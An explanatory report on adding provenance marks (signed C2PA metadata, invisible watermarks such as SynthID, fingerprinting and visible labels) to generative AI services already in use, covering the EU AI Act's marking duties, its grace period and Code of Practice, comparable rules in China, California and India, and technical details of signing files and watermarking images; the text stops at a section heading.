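# Adding Provenance Marks to Generative AI Systems Already in Use

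## What is provenance marking, and why is it hard to add late?

Provenance marking attaches a signal to a picture, sound recording, video or passage of text so that software can identify it as generated or altered by AI. It depends on the cooperation of the company that runs the generator, which must add the signal and give other people a way to find it. In ordinary AI detection, by contrast, a program examines an unmarked item and guesses from its features whether a machine made it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, once offered a detector of that kind and later withdrew it, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026).

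Many generators reached the public before their makers had built in any such signal. Those makers now have to add one to a service that people already use, which is called a retrofit. In the European Union, generators on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking requirement, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page.

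### Four techniques

A phone usually saves the time, place and camera settings in the same file as a photograph. This information is called metadata, and anyone can edit it. Signed metadata adds a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that stops matching if someone changes the file or the record. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft helped to found. The group's public name for a signed record is a Content Credential. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) found C2PA records in the images they generated with ChatGPT, so a picture downloaded from there is likely to have one.

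A valid record establishes who signed it and that the file has not changed since, but not that the picture shows a real event. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that a viewer should trust the content only as far as they trust the signer. A Content Credential also doesn't by itself mean that AI was used. The Google Pixel 10 phone and the Leica M11-P camera support the same standard for ordinary photographs, so software has to read what the record contains. C2PA acknowledges in its explainer that anyone can remove the record.

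A watermark consists of tiny changes to the pixels, sound waves or word choices in the content itself, which people do not notice but a matching detector can find. Google puts one, called SynthID, into all the images its AI generates. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. A detection is strong evidence that the picture passed through a generator using that watermark. It does not show what people did to the picture afterwards, and a skilled attacker can remove a watermark or copy one onto a genuine photograph. Text has the least room for a watermark. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview by the US standards agency, gives the extreme case of "1 + 1 =", where nobody could tell whether a machine wrote the answer because there is only one sensible answer.

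Fingerprinting identifies content without changing it. Software computes a compact description of an item, stores it in a database, and later checks whether a new item matches. YouTube's Content ID finds copyrighted material in uploads this way. A provider of generative AI can do the same with its own output, or log everything it generates. A match shows only that an item closely resembles one in the database, since two different pictures can produce the same fingerprint. Young and colleagues recommend that a person review each match, which requires storing more than the fingerprint and raises the cost.

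The fourth technique is a visible or audible label. Snapchat, for example, puts a small ghost icon on its AI-generated pictures. People can notice a label without software, but it proves very little, because anyone can crop the icon out or paste it onto a photo taken with a camera.

Each technique fails in some cases, so the EU's voluntary code of practice asks most signatories to use at least two, normally signed metadata and a watermark, according to *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) on the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. If the watermark contains an identifier, software can also use it to look up a stored copy of the signed metadata after the file has lost its own.

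### Marks and labels

A mark is meant to be read by software, while a label is meant for people. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count a mark as machine-readable if software can easily recognise and extract it without human help. Usage elsewhere is less consistent. Engineers often call a visible logo a "perceptible watermark", so "watermark" can refer to both Snapchat's ghost, which is meant for people, and Google's hidden pattern, which is meant for software.

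Software can turn a mark into a label, as when a social network finds a hidden watermark in a picture and displays "AI-generated" beside it. Somebody then has to decide what the label should say and when it should appear. The label can mislead even when the mark is accurate. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) criticises this conversion when the label is applied to work that a person made with an AI tool.

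EU law also gives the two jobs to different parties. The provider, which supplies the AI system under its own name, must mark the output. The deployer, which uses the system professionally, must label certain content, chiefly deep fakes, which are images, audio or video that could pass for authentic. In the Commission's example, someone who makes a deep fake for a family Christmas card does not have to label it, because the use is private, but the company that supplied the generator must still mark the image.

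Platforms, which distribute content that other people made, are in neither group. The European Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but the AI Act does not oblige them to. A company can have several roles. For example, a business that builds its own generator and publishes deep fakes made with it has to do both the marking and the labelling.

### From the generator to the viewer

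Suppose a marketing assistant at a travel agency wants a picture of a real beach without crowds and types the request into a small company's image app. The app forwards the request to a model that a larger developer runs and rents out through an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another's. The developer can add a watermark while its servers generate the image or just afterward.

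The app company then writes the pixels to a file and offers a download button. It controls the export, including the file format and any signed record. It is also the provider under EU law because the app carries its name.

Once the assistant has downloaded the file, the agency controls it. She may crop the picture in an editing program that does not support Content Credentials, and the old record will no longer match the pixels. The agency also decides about the label. The picture shows an invented scene on a real beach, so it would probably count as a deep fake, and the agency, as deployer, would have to give its audience a notice.

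Next the agency posts the picture on a social network, and control passes to the platform. Many platforms discard metadata on upload to save bandwidth and protect privacy. A platform may also ask the uploader to declare AI use, for example with a switch on the upload form, or scan the file for marks, as *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) describes. Finally the platform's app displays the picture on a viewer's phone, with or without a label. A viewer who wants to check the mark needs a copy that still carries it and access to the right detector. Access can be limited. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, currently opens its text-watermark detector only to eligible organisations such as regulators, news media and fact-checkers, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

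Four businesses handled the beach picture before the viewer saw it, and if any one of them had lost the mark, the viewer would not have learned where the picture came from. Google runs both generators and large platforms, so it can coordinate most of these steps itself, while the small app company controls only one.

### Two error rates

The signature on a signed record either matches or doesn't, but a watermark detector gives a statistical result. It measures how well an item fits the hidden pattern and estimates how probable such a fit would be if nobody had applied the watermark, as *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains. Someone has to choose the score at which the detector flags an item. A stricter threshold flags fewer unmarked items by mistake but misses more marked ones.

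The true-positive rate is the share of marked items that the detector finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of unmarked items that it wrongly flags.

When marked pictures become rarer, a larger share of a detector's flags are wrong, even if its error rates stay the same. In a set of 1,000 pictures, 100 of them marked, a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% finds 95 of the marked pictures and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900, so 9 of its 104 flags are wrong. In a set of 10,000 pictures, again with 100 marked, it still finds 95 but wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

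For this reason, engineers usually fix a very low false-positive rate first and then measure how many marked items the detector still finds. Gowal and colleagues compared watermarks at a rate of 0.1%, which would cut the false flags in the second example from 99 to about 10. Even at that rate, a platform that scanned a billion unmarked pictures would wrongly flag a million, and Gowal and colleagues expect platforms and search engines eventually to check most of the content that people share online.

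### What a missing mark means

A watermark detector's true-positive rate is measured only on marked items. A picture from a generator that never applied the watermark is unmarked, like a real photograph, so even a perfect detector would not flag it. A missing mark is therefore no evidence that a person made the content, unless we know that every plausible generator marks its output and that the mark would have survived any later copying or editing.

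Neither condition holds now. Anthropic lists ways that text or files from its own models can end up without a detectable mark. The model may have produced them before it supported marking. Someone may have paraphrased or translated the text, or the passage may be too short for a reliable signal. A screenshot or format conversion may have removed a file's metadata. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials.

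Finding a mark also does not prove that AI wrote the text. People use Claude to proofread and translate, so a marked essay may have a human author who asked for help with punctuation. Anthropic describes a detection as a signal that is not fully conclusive.

Positive evidence that a photograph is genuine requires a record made at the moment of capture, such as a signing camera provides. Young and colleagues do not regard records from an ordinary offline camera as high-confidence unless the signing keys sit in secure hardware inside the device, because the signing process can be tampered with.

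### Why the early generators had so little

Developers of the generators that spread between 2022 and 2024 were competing on quality, and Gowal and colleagues at Google say that in this race watermarking "can be an afterthought". Marking tools were also new. Google announced SynthID for images in August 2023, and in November 2024 NIST was still warning that nobody had fully examined how well many of the techniques worked. Commercial incentives were mixed. Customers often want output with no trace of AI in it, but large developers have a reason to recognise AI output, since models that train on too much of it get worse.

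In 2025, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generation systems for provenance marks. They gave each system one neutral prompt ("A PhD student") and one for an obvious deep fake, then looked for marks in the image files and the documentation. They found machine-readable marks in 19 systems, or 38%. Marks were much more common among companies that ran their own models, at 8 out of 10. Twelve of the 19 systems relied on metadata, which is easy to remove, and only five of those twelve followed the C2PA standard.

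According to *AI Watermarking*, only Google, Meta and Amazon were known to have deployed invisible watermarks by September 2025, but Rijsbosch and colleagues detected them in eight systems. Six of those were apps that did not disclose the watermark, which came from an open-source library used with popular open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Many other apps built on the same models had no detectable watermark, so whether a picture carried one depended on choices that users could not see.

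### Adding the mark to a running service

A company that adds marking late has to fit it into its serving code while customers are using it. This code receives each request, runs the model and returns the result. Google's SynthID marks the finished image and leaves the model unchanged, so one watermark works with any generator. But this adds a step, which Gowal and colleagues aim to keep to no more than a single-digit percentage of the generation time, and users must not notice any loss of quality.

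Customers have also built products around the unmarked service, and some of the formats they depend on are hard to mark. Plain text cannot hold metadata, and Young and colleagues know of no robust watermark for pure black-and-white images. Anthropic also warns that Claude Sonnet 4.6's text watermark may be unreliable if developers change the default settings that control how freely the model varies its word choice.

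Contracts are another obstacle. The app company in the beach example can rely on the model developer's watermark, but it remains responsible to the regulator if that watermark is inadequate. If the company's agreement with the developer dates from before marking became a duty, it may not entitle the company to a watermark or a detector. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the marks large developers used in their own products did not automatically reach apps built on the same models.

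Partners have their own timetables. Customers can reach Claude directly or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic's page lists coverage separately for each route. Its recent models have text watermarks on direct access, text watermarks on cloud access, and Content Credentials in files. Four older models, including Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, have only one of the three. For three models, the rollout on Amazon's Bedrock service was not due to finish until 10 November, three weeks before the EU deadline.

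Users have also grown used to unmarked output, and some pay for it. In the 2025 audit, nine of the 50 image systems put a visible notice on their pictures, and five of those nine let users remove it by ticking a box or buying a subscription. Making marks compulsory would take away an option that some providers have been selling.

An update to the generator also cannot mark the pictures and texts it has already produced, which are now on other people's computers and websites. A new watermark detector will not flag them, just as it does not flag human work. Fingerprinting could identify some of this older content because it needs no signal inside the content, but only if the provider kept its old outputs or fingerprints of them. NIST mentions the idea only in a footnote, because nobody had yet studied in depth whether it works, whether it scales, or how it would affect the privacy of the people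 whose requests the provider had stored.

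## What must existing generators do, and by when?

Since 2 December 2026, a company that offers a generative AI system in the European Union has had to mark the system's output, regardless of when the system launched. This duty comes from Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act and applies to providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text, including providers based outside the EU. The provider must mark the output in a machine-readable format, and people must be able to detect that AI generated or manipulated it. According to the European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026, a company that watermarks every picture but gives nobody a way to find the watermark has not complied.

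The Act also requires providers to inform people "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". The Commission interprets this more narrowly than the wording suggests, as the moment when someone opens the detection tool to check a particular item, so a notice doesn't have to appear beside each picture. A provider can therefore meet its duty even if most viewers never learn where a picture came from.

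The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they show how regulators are likely to read it, including what falls outside it. Source code, very short outputs and standard edits such as spelling correction need no mark. Neither do technical documents that stay inside a company, if it has safeguards to keep them there. A video game that generates scenes as people play may also go unmarked if marking is not technically feasible, nobody records the scenes, and the players know that AI makes them.

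### Effective, reliable, robust and interoperable

Article 50(2) sets four quality requirements for marking and detection. In the Commission's reading, a solution is effective if it can detect the provider's marks and lets people tell the system's output from other content. It is reliable if it does both accurately under normal conditions, with unaltered files, for every kind of content the system generates. A watermark that works on detailed photographs but fails on flat cartoons would have a reliability problem.

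Robustness means that detection remains accurate after someone has changed the content, whether by ordinary cropping and compression or in a deliberate attack. Interoperability means that detection should work across providers, whichever marking technique each uses, so that someone checking a picture does not need to guess which generator made it.

All four apply only "as far as this is technically feasible", which the Commission judges objectively. A small app company cannot argue that marking is infeasible because it has no engineers to spare, but providers do not have to use techniques that are not yet available. They must follow the generally acknowledged state of the art, meaning accepted good practice rather than the newest experimental research, and update their marks as that practice improves. Cost is a separate consideration. For example, the Commission accepts a less robust metadata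 mark alone for a car's navigation system, where the output is mainly instructions and cannot leave the vehicle.

IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, concludes that no technical solution currently meets all four requirements. The Commission judges a provider's techniques together, so a watermark can make up for the fragility of signed metadata.

No EU document sets a maximum error rate. A provider could call its detector reliable at a false-positive rate of 1% while a competitor insisted on 0.1%, and a regulator would have no official figure for deciding between them.

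### The four-month grace period

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems launched on or after that date had to comply from their first day. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, had given older systems more time. Under the new Article 111(4), providers of generative systems placed on the market before 2 August had to "take the necessary steps" to comply by 2 December. The stated reason was to let them adapt without disrupting the market.

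The length of the period was a compromise, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. The European Commission and the Council, which represents the member states, wanted a deadline of 2 February 2027, while Parliament wanted 2 November 2026. They settled on four months. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, so a cautious company had to prepare for August anyway.

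Only the marking and detection duties were postponed. From 2 August, chatbots had to tell people they were talking to an AI, and deployers had to label deep fakes. So for four months, an advertising agency could have to label a deep fake even though the provider of the tool it used did not yet have to mark it.

Content generated before 2 August needs no mark or label, even if it is still circulating. The Commission encourages deployers to label old deep fakes but does not expect them to audit their archives or change packaging they have already printed. The rule for text is stricter. If a company generated an article on a matter of public interest before 2 August and publishes it afterwards, it has to label the article, unless an exception such as editorial review applies.

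The Commission's guidelines do not address pictures that a legacy system generated between 2 August and 2 December. The provider had no duty to mark them at the time, so it presumably does not have to mark them now. This is an inference from the dates, which the Commission has not confirmed.

### Does an updated system count as new?

Suppose a company launched an image app in 2025 and replaced the model behind it in September 2026. The company would have until December to mark the app's output if the app was still the same system, but marking would be due in September if the new model made it a new system.

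The law does not settle when changes to an existing generator make it count as a new one. For high-risk AI systems, such as those that help select job applicants, the Omnibus has an explicit test: an older system keeps its exemption until its design changes significantly. The article on marking contains no such test, and a footnote in the Commission's guidelines says that the high-risk exemption does not carry over to the transparency duties. So the provider of an image app cannot assume that this test applies.

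Whether a new model released under an existing product name keeps the exemption can be argued either way. Article 111(4) refers to systems that "have been placed on the market", without mentioning versions, and a company that keeps the same product name and users can reasonably say that its system was on the market before August. But the period was meant to give providers time to adapt existing products, and a company installing a new model anyway has a good opportunity to add a watermark. If any new model could inherit the exemption, a provider could have launched almost anything under an old name.

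The guidelines are clearer about a business that modifies another's generative system, for instance with new training data, and offers it under its own name. That business becomes the provider of a new system. If it did this in September, it probably had no grace period.

The question matters less now that old and new systems have the same duty. It could still affect a company's liability for the months before December, because authorities consider how long an infringement lasted when they set a fine, and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has five years to act.

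### What the Code of Practice adds

Six independent experts drafted the European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the law. The main advantage of signing is simpler supervision, because regulators will focus on whether the company has carried out the Code's measures. They may also reduce a fine because of those measures. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, and the Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's and explain any gaps.

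The Code usually requires two layers, signed metadata and a watermark. One layer is enough for plain text and for products such as the car navigation system. A provider may also use a single technique if it can prove that the technique performs at least as well as the two together. Fingerprinting and logging are optional and never sufficient alone.

Signatories also promise to try to keep existing metadata in files that users upload, and to adopt terms of use that prohibit deliberately removing it. They may not offer tools designed to defeat machine-readable marks. Visible labels are optional for providers, so an image app may still charge customers to remove its logo as long as the hidden mark stays.

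The Code is most specific about testing. Signatories must check that marks can still be detected after screenshots, recompression, cropping, file format changes, and printing and scanning. The tests also include playing audio aloud and re-recording it, and paraphrasing and translating text. Signatories must also consider attackers who remove a mark or copy one onto other content. They test before launch and regularly afterwards, using internal benchmarks because there are no agreed public ones yet. For now, each provider largely decides what counts as a pass, subject to review by the authorities.

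#### A free detector

Each signatory must provide a way to detect every kind of mark it uses, and in principle the tool must be free. If running the detector is expensive, a provider with fewer than one million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee to people who make very large numbers of requests. Regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups always get free and unlimited access.

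A provider must let the general public use its detector if the public may see the content. But text watermarks are less reliable, so a provider may limit detection of them to verified experts, as Anthropic does, until better methods become standard.

If a provider changes its watermark, the Code also requires the new detector to recognise content marked with the old one. A company that closes down must give its detector to the authorities if it developed the tool itself and nobody is replacing it.

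#### Finding the right detector

C2PA and similar standards already let different programs read the same signed metadata. Watermarks have no equivalent standard, so a journalist with a picture of unknown origin may have to try one company's detector after another. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection interoperable, two months after the deadline for older systems to start marking their output.

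They can do this by adopting a common access method, so that one program can send a picture to the relevant detectors and interpret the results. They can also place a publicly readable signpost in the content showing software which detector to use, set up a shared detection service that other signatories can join, or find another solution that works comparably well. An earlier draft would have required a publicly readable watermark in all audio, images and video, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) by the international law firm Freshfields. That watermark is now just one of the options.

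The choice between a signpost and a common access method affects accuracy as well as convenience. If a program checked an unmarked photograph with 100 detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and independent errors, the chance that at least one would flag it is about 9.5%. A signpost reduces this risk because the program runs only the detector it names. With a common access method, the program would need some other way to narrow the search, or much stricter thresholds.

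### Who has signed, and who has not

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the Code for providers and 219 the part for deployers, according to the European Commission's list. Some signed both, so the total was 266, up from about 190 at the end of July. Providers that signed include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, the image-model company Black Forest Labs and the video company Synthesia.

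Companies that sell marking or detection tools may also sign the provider section, and the signatories include the airline Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona, so the figure of 103 is not a count of generators.

Several important developers are missing from that section. xAI, Amazon, Apple and Adobe had not signed, nor had the image developers Midjourney and Stability AI, the video company Runway, the synthetic voice company ElevenLabs, or the Chinese developers ByteDance and DeepSeek. They have the same legal duty as the signatories, and a company that has not signed may still mark its output. Amazon had already deployed an invisible watermark by September 2025. But without these signatures, a regulator has no common set of promises against which to check some of the most widely used image, voice and video generators.

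### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and for somewhat larger ones that the EU calls small mid-caps, the lower amount applies. A company with a turnover of EUR 2 billion could face a fine of up to EUR 60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of EUR 2 million could face up to EUR 60,000.

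National authorities do most of the enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the AI Office is responsible when the same company supplies both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, or when the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. The AI Office would normally oversee ChatGPT, while a national authority would normally oversee a small company's app built on another company's model. Anyone who believes a provider has broken the rules can complain. The AI Office can impose daily penalties on a company that ignores its decisions.

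The deadline for older systems passed four days ago. In *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a newsletter post published that day, Jarovsky (2026) sets out the possible fines but mentions no case against a provider. An early fine is unlikely because an authority must first investigate and hear the company. When the AI Office reaches a decision on a fine, it must publish the decision and name the company.

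### China, California and India

By early 2026, China, California and India had also adopted marking laws. None of these laws gave systems already in use a separate grace period, so each had one starting date for old and new generators. The table shows the rules as adopted, with the EU's for comparison.

| | Starting date | Extra time for existing systems | Visible label from the generator | Covers text |
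|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2 August 2026 | Four months | Optional | Yes |
| China | 1 September 2025 | None | Required where output could mislead people | Yes |
| California | 2 August 2026 | None | Users must have the option | No |
| India | 20 February 2026 | None | Required for realistic content | No |

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content require providers to put a hidden record in the file's metadata that identifies the service, and encourage but don't require watermarks. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must first make the user responsible for labelling it, and must keep a log for at least six months. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden record and tell viewers when they find one. The EU's AI Act encourages platforms to do this but doesn't require it.

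California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to generators with more than one million monthly users. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool. The penalty is USD 5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. An amendment, AB 853, moved the law's start date from January to August 2026. The amendment also requires large platforms to preserve and display provenance data from January 2027, and gives makers of cameras and phones duties from 2028.

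India gave companies the least time. The government published its amended IT rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. Services that generate realistic synthetic images, audio or video must label them prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Large social networks must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic, and take technical steps to check the answer.

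A hidden watermark and signed metadata would cover much of what the EU and California require of an image generator, but China and India also require visible labels on many pictures. A company that serves all four markets has to vary its output by country or put a visible label on every image.

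## How is marking added to a running image, audio or video service?

A company that follows the EU's code of practice normally has to change its existing image generator to add signed metadata to every file and a watermark to the pixels. Signing is much the same for every company. The code specifies digitally signed, time-stamped metadata without naming a standard, but IPTC concludes that only C2PA fits the description. Companies have more choice about the watermark, and some kinds require changes to the model.

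### Signing one PNG

In the beach example, when the marketing assistant clicks the download button, the app company's server writes the finished pixels to a PNG file. A PNG is a series of blocks called chunks. One gives the picture's width and height, others hold the compressed pixels, and optional chunks can hold extra information. Signing adds an optional chunk containing the signed record and does not change the pixels. C2PA (2026) describes the procedure in version 2.3 of its technical specification.

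The signing software first records what happened, in statements that C2PA calls assertions. Every ordinary record needs at least one assertion about actions. For the beach picture, the action is "created", and the software adds the source type "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", a standard code for media that a trained AI model produced. Without that code, the record would show who signed the file but not that AI made it.

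The software then ties the statement to this particular file by running the file's chunks through a hash function, usually SHA-256, which turns any amount of data into a 256-bit number. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same number. For PNGs, C2PA's implementation guidance strongly recommends listing the chunks by name with their hashes, rather than hashing a range of bytes. The software must leave out the chunk that will contain the record, because the hashes go inside it.

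**The claim.** Next the software lists the assertions in a claim, which contains a hash of each one and the name of the program that made the record. The claim separates the signer's own statements from information that came from elsewhere. For example, if the app lets the assistant type in a caption, it goes in the second group, and the company does not vouch for it.

The app company has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. It signs the claim with the private key. The signature protects both the assertions and the picture, because the claim contains hashes of the assertions, and one of the assertions contains hashes of the picture. If someone replaces the pixels or deletes the statement about AI, the hashes no longer match.

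A public key doesn't show who owns it, so the software attaches a certificate in which a certificate authority confirms that the key belongs to a named organisation. Websites use the same kind of certificate for secure connections. The file also includes any intermediate certificates that link the organisation's certificate to a root authority, whose own certificate the reader's software should already have.

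Certificates expire, often long before people stop sharing a picture. Without a time stamp, the record stops being valid when the certificate expires or its issuer revokes it. The software therefore sends a hash computed from the signature to an independent time-stamping authority, which never sees the picture and returns a signed statement of the date and time.

**Embedding.** According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, an earlier version of the specification, the finished record goes into a PNG chunk named "caBX", preferably ahead of the pixels. The chunk's type marks it as not safe to copy, so under the PNG rules an editor that doesn't recognise it should leave it out when saving a changed picture.

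**The reader's check.** A viewer's software repeats the calculations. It hashes the assertions and the picture again, compares the results with the stored numbers, and uses the public key to check the signature. It also checks the time stamp and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. C2PA defines three levels of success for the record:

- Well-Formed: the record follows the rules of the specification.
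- Valid: the signature also matches, and the certificate was in date and not revoked.
- Trusted: the certificate also leads back to an authority on a list that the software accepts.

The last step matters because anyone can create a certificate with a famous company's name on it. A file signed that way could be Valid but would not be Trusted. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, includes a sample result that lists the status "trusted", the issuer's legal name, the model and the time of generation.

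Some researchers think even this check is too weak for certain uses. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a short summary of a technical study of C2PA, warns that relying on the standard too early could mislead users, platforms and policymakers. It advises against using C2PA for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence yet.

### What the service needs for signing

A small company does not have to write the signing code itself. The open-source library *c2pa 0.85.2* on docs.rs, for example, already handles the "caBX" chunk. Most of the work is in connecting that code to a service with customers.

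The company first needs a certificate and a safe place for the private key. Anyone who copied the key could sign any file in the company's name, so companies usually keep keys in special hardware or a key-management service that signs on request and never releases the key. The company also has to renew the certificate before it expires and be able to revoke it if the key is stolen. Revocation also invalidates genuine records that have no time stamp, which is a good reason to time-stamp every file from the start.

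Signing takes time, partly because the server may have to contact a time-stamping authority and the certificate's issuer. C2PA recommends signing as rarely as possible, at significant moments such as creation or export. An image app might therefore sign when the user clicks "download" and not each time it displays the picture. If the time-stamping authority is offline, the company must either make the user wait or deliver the file without a time stamp. C2PA permits the second option, and the company can add the time stamp later by updating the record, but only while it still has the file.

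Signing also has to come last. The watermark alters pixels, so the server must add it, and do any resizing or compression, before calculating the hashes. Many websites use a delivery network that converts pictures to a smaller format on the way to the user. Unless that network can sign the converted files, the company has to switch off the conversion for downloads.

#### File types

The location of the record depends on the file format. WAV, AVI and WebP files hold it at the end, while an MP3 holds it in the same kind of tag that can store a song's title. A JPEG holds it before the image data, in segments of at most 64 kilobytes, so the length of the record affects where the image data begins. Because the exact length isn't known until after signing, the software reserves some empty space, hashes the rest of the file, signs, and fills in the reserved space. C2PA recommends reserving 25 kilobytes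 for the signature at first. If that is too little, the software starts again with more space.

BMP, an old image format, cannot hold a provenance record. A company that offers BMP downloads has to keep the record on a server, in what C2PA calls a manifest repository, or stop offering the format.

#### Previews and cached files

A thumbnail has different bytes from the full-size picture, so the two cannot share a hash. The provenance record may also be larger than the thumbnail. A company can sign each size separately, store the records elsewhere, or leave its previews unsigned and rely on the watermark. If it leaves them unsigned, a user who saves the preview instead of clicking "download" gets a file without a record.

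Pictures made before the update will remain unsigned in the service's cache, a temporary store that speeds up delivery, until the company clears them. The service can sign older pictures in a user's history when the user next downloads them, and C2PA also supports separate records for files that predate the standard. Marking only some of a user's pictures may confuse people.

#### Streamed video

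A film can take up several gigabytes, and a player can't download all of it before checking the hash. C2PA therefore lets the signer divide an MP4 video into pieces and hash each one. The software then hashes those hashes in pairs and repeats this until one is left at the top, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. The player can check each piece as it arrives, using only a few other hashes from the tree. If the signed record of a 1,024-piece video holds only the top hash, the player needs ten others to check each piece.

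Live broadcasts are harder to sign because the video isn't finished when signing starts. C2PA announced that version 2.3 of its specification supports them. One of the specification's two methods uses a separate record for each segment of the stream. Segments can also have increasing sequence numbers, which would help a player detect when one is missing or out of order.

### Where a watermark can enter

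Most image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture that fits the prompt emerges. Many of them work on a compressed version of the picture, which a part of the model called the decoder then turns into pixels. A developer can add a watermark in the starting noise, in the decoder, or in the finished picture.

Google's SynthID uses a separate encoder, a neural network that takes the finished picture and returns a slightly altered copy. A second network, the detector, learns to recognise the alterations. Because the encoder needs only pixels, Google could also run it on pictures already in a user's history.

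**The model's decoder.** The developer can instead fine-tune the decoder, which means training it a little further, so that every picture it produces contains the watermark. The best-known early example is Stable Signature, which Pierre Fernandez and colleagues published in 2023. They fine-tuned the decoder until a detector network could read the same fixed string of bits in all its pictures, and left the rest of the model unchanged. This approach suits open-weight models because the watermark comes with the model and doesn't depend on each app running an extra program.

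The generator can also start from noise that looks random but follows a secret pattern. To find the watermark, the detector runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the original noise, then compares that estimate with the pattern.

| | Is retraining needed? | Generation speed | Quality | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encoder | No | One extra step | Slight change to each picture | Fast, with one detector for all generators |
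| Fine-tuned decoder | Yes, but only the decoder | No extra step | Depends on the fine-tuning, hard to measure separately | May need a new detector for each model |
| Starting noise | No | Almost no effect | No loss in each picture, but possibly less variety | Slow, and depends on the model |

The main argument against the separate encoder is that it always reduces quality somewhat, as Gowal and colleagues acknowledge, whereas some starting-noise methods provably do not. But those methods can make the pictures more alike, and lost variety is very hard to test for. The effect of a separate encoder is easier to test, because the company can show people the same picture with and without the watermark and ask whether they see a difference.

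The encoder also has an advantage in the compute needed for detection. Google expects detectors to run far more often than generators, so a method that saves a moment during generation but runs a large model backwards for every check could use much more compute overall.

Google's services also use many generators and replace them often. A watermark built into the model would have to be redone after each replacement, and platforms would need to run more and more detectors. The separate encoder stays the same, and it can include an identifier in the watermark to show which model or customer produced the picture.

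The error rates are difficult to compare. Researchers often calculate the very low false-positive rates of in-model and starting-noise watermarks from statistical assumptions, without testing enough unmarked pictures to measure them directly. Gowal and colleagues consider these calculations misleading because the bits that a detector reads from unmarked pictures don't behave like fair coin flips. Their experiments cover only separate encoders, so they don't show which of the three approaches makes the fewest errors.

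### SynthID-Image in detail

Google trains the encoder and the detector together. In simplified form, the training solves this problem:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

Here x is a picture, f is the encoder, g is the detector, and τ is a random everyday change such as cropping or compression. The penalty ℓ is high when the detector gives the wrong answer. The bracketed expression adds the penalty for missing a watermarked picture to the penalty for flagging an unmarked one, and training minimises its average over many pictures and changes. The condition on the right limits the visible difference d between the original and the watermarked copy to ε. Raising ε makes the watermark easier to detect but also easier to see.

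Storing more information has a cost too. A longer identifier leaves a weaker signal for each bit, unless the encoder changes the picture more.

Google tested SynthID-O, a version of its SynthID watermark that it offers to partners, against seven other watermarks from the research literature. For each watermark, it collected 10,000 ratings on 1,000 AI-generated pictures, half for watermarked copies and half for unmarked ones. Raters looked for visible flaws without seeing the two copies together. SynthID-O added the fewest flaws, and StegaStamp, an older watermark that resists many changes to the image very well, added the most. Some watermarks that did well on automatic quality scores did badly with the human raters, so those scores alone are not a reliable measure of visible quality.

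The detection test used 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday change, and the threshold was set for an average false-positive rate of 0.1% under the most severe changes. The table gives the true-positive rates for SynthID-O and Watermark Anything (WAM), an open-source model from Meta that came second overall.

| Changes to the picture | SynthID-O | WAM |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
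| All kinds, most severe setting | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Several changes combined, most severe setting | 98.06% | 55.96% |

These figures are for photographs that people might mistake for news pictures. Drawings, logos and images with few colours are harder to watermark invisibly, and the detection test did not include them. It also covered only ordinary changes to the images, not deliberate attacks. A company with a cartoon generator would need to run its own test before promising regulators similar results.

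The researchers used one threshold for all 30 changes. Earlier studies often used a different threshold for each change, which made their detectors look better than they would be in practice, where a detector has no information about how an image was changed.

#### Setting the threshold in service

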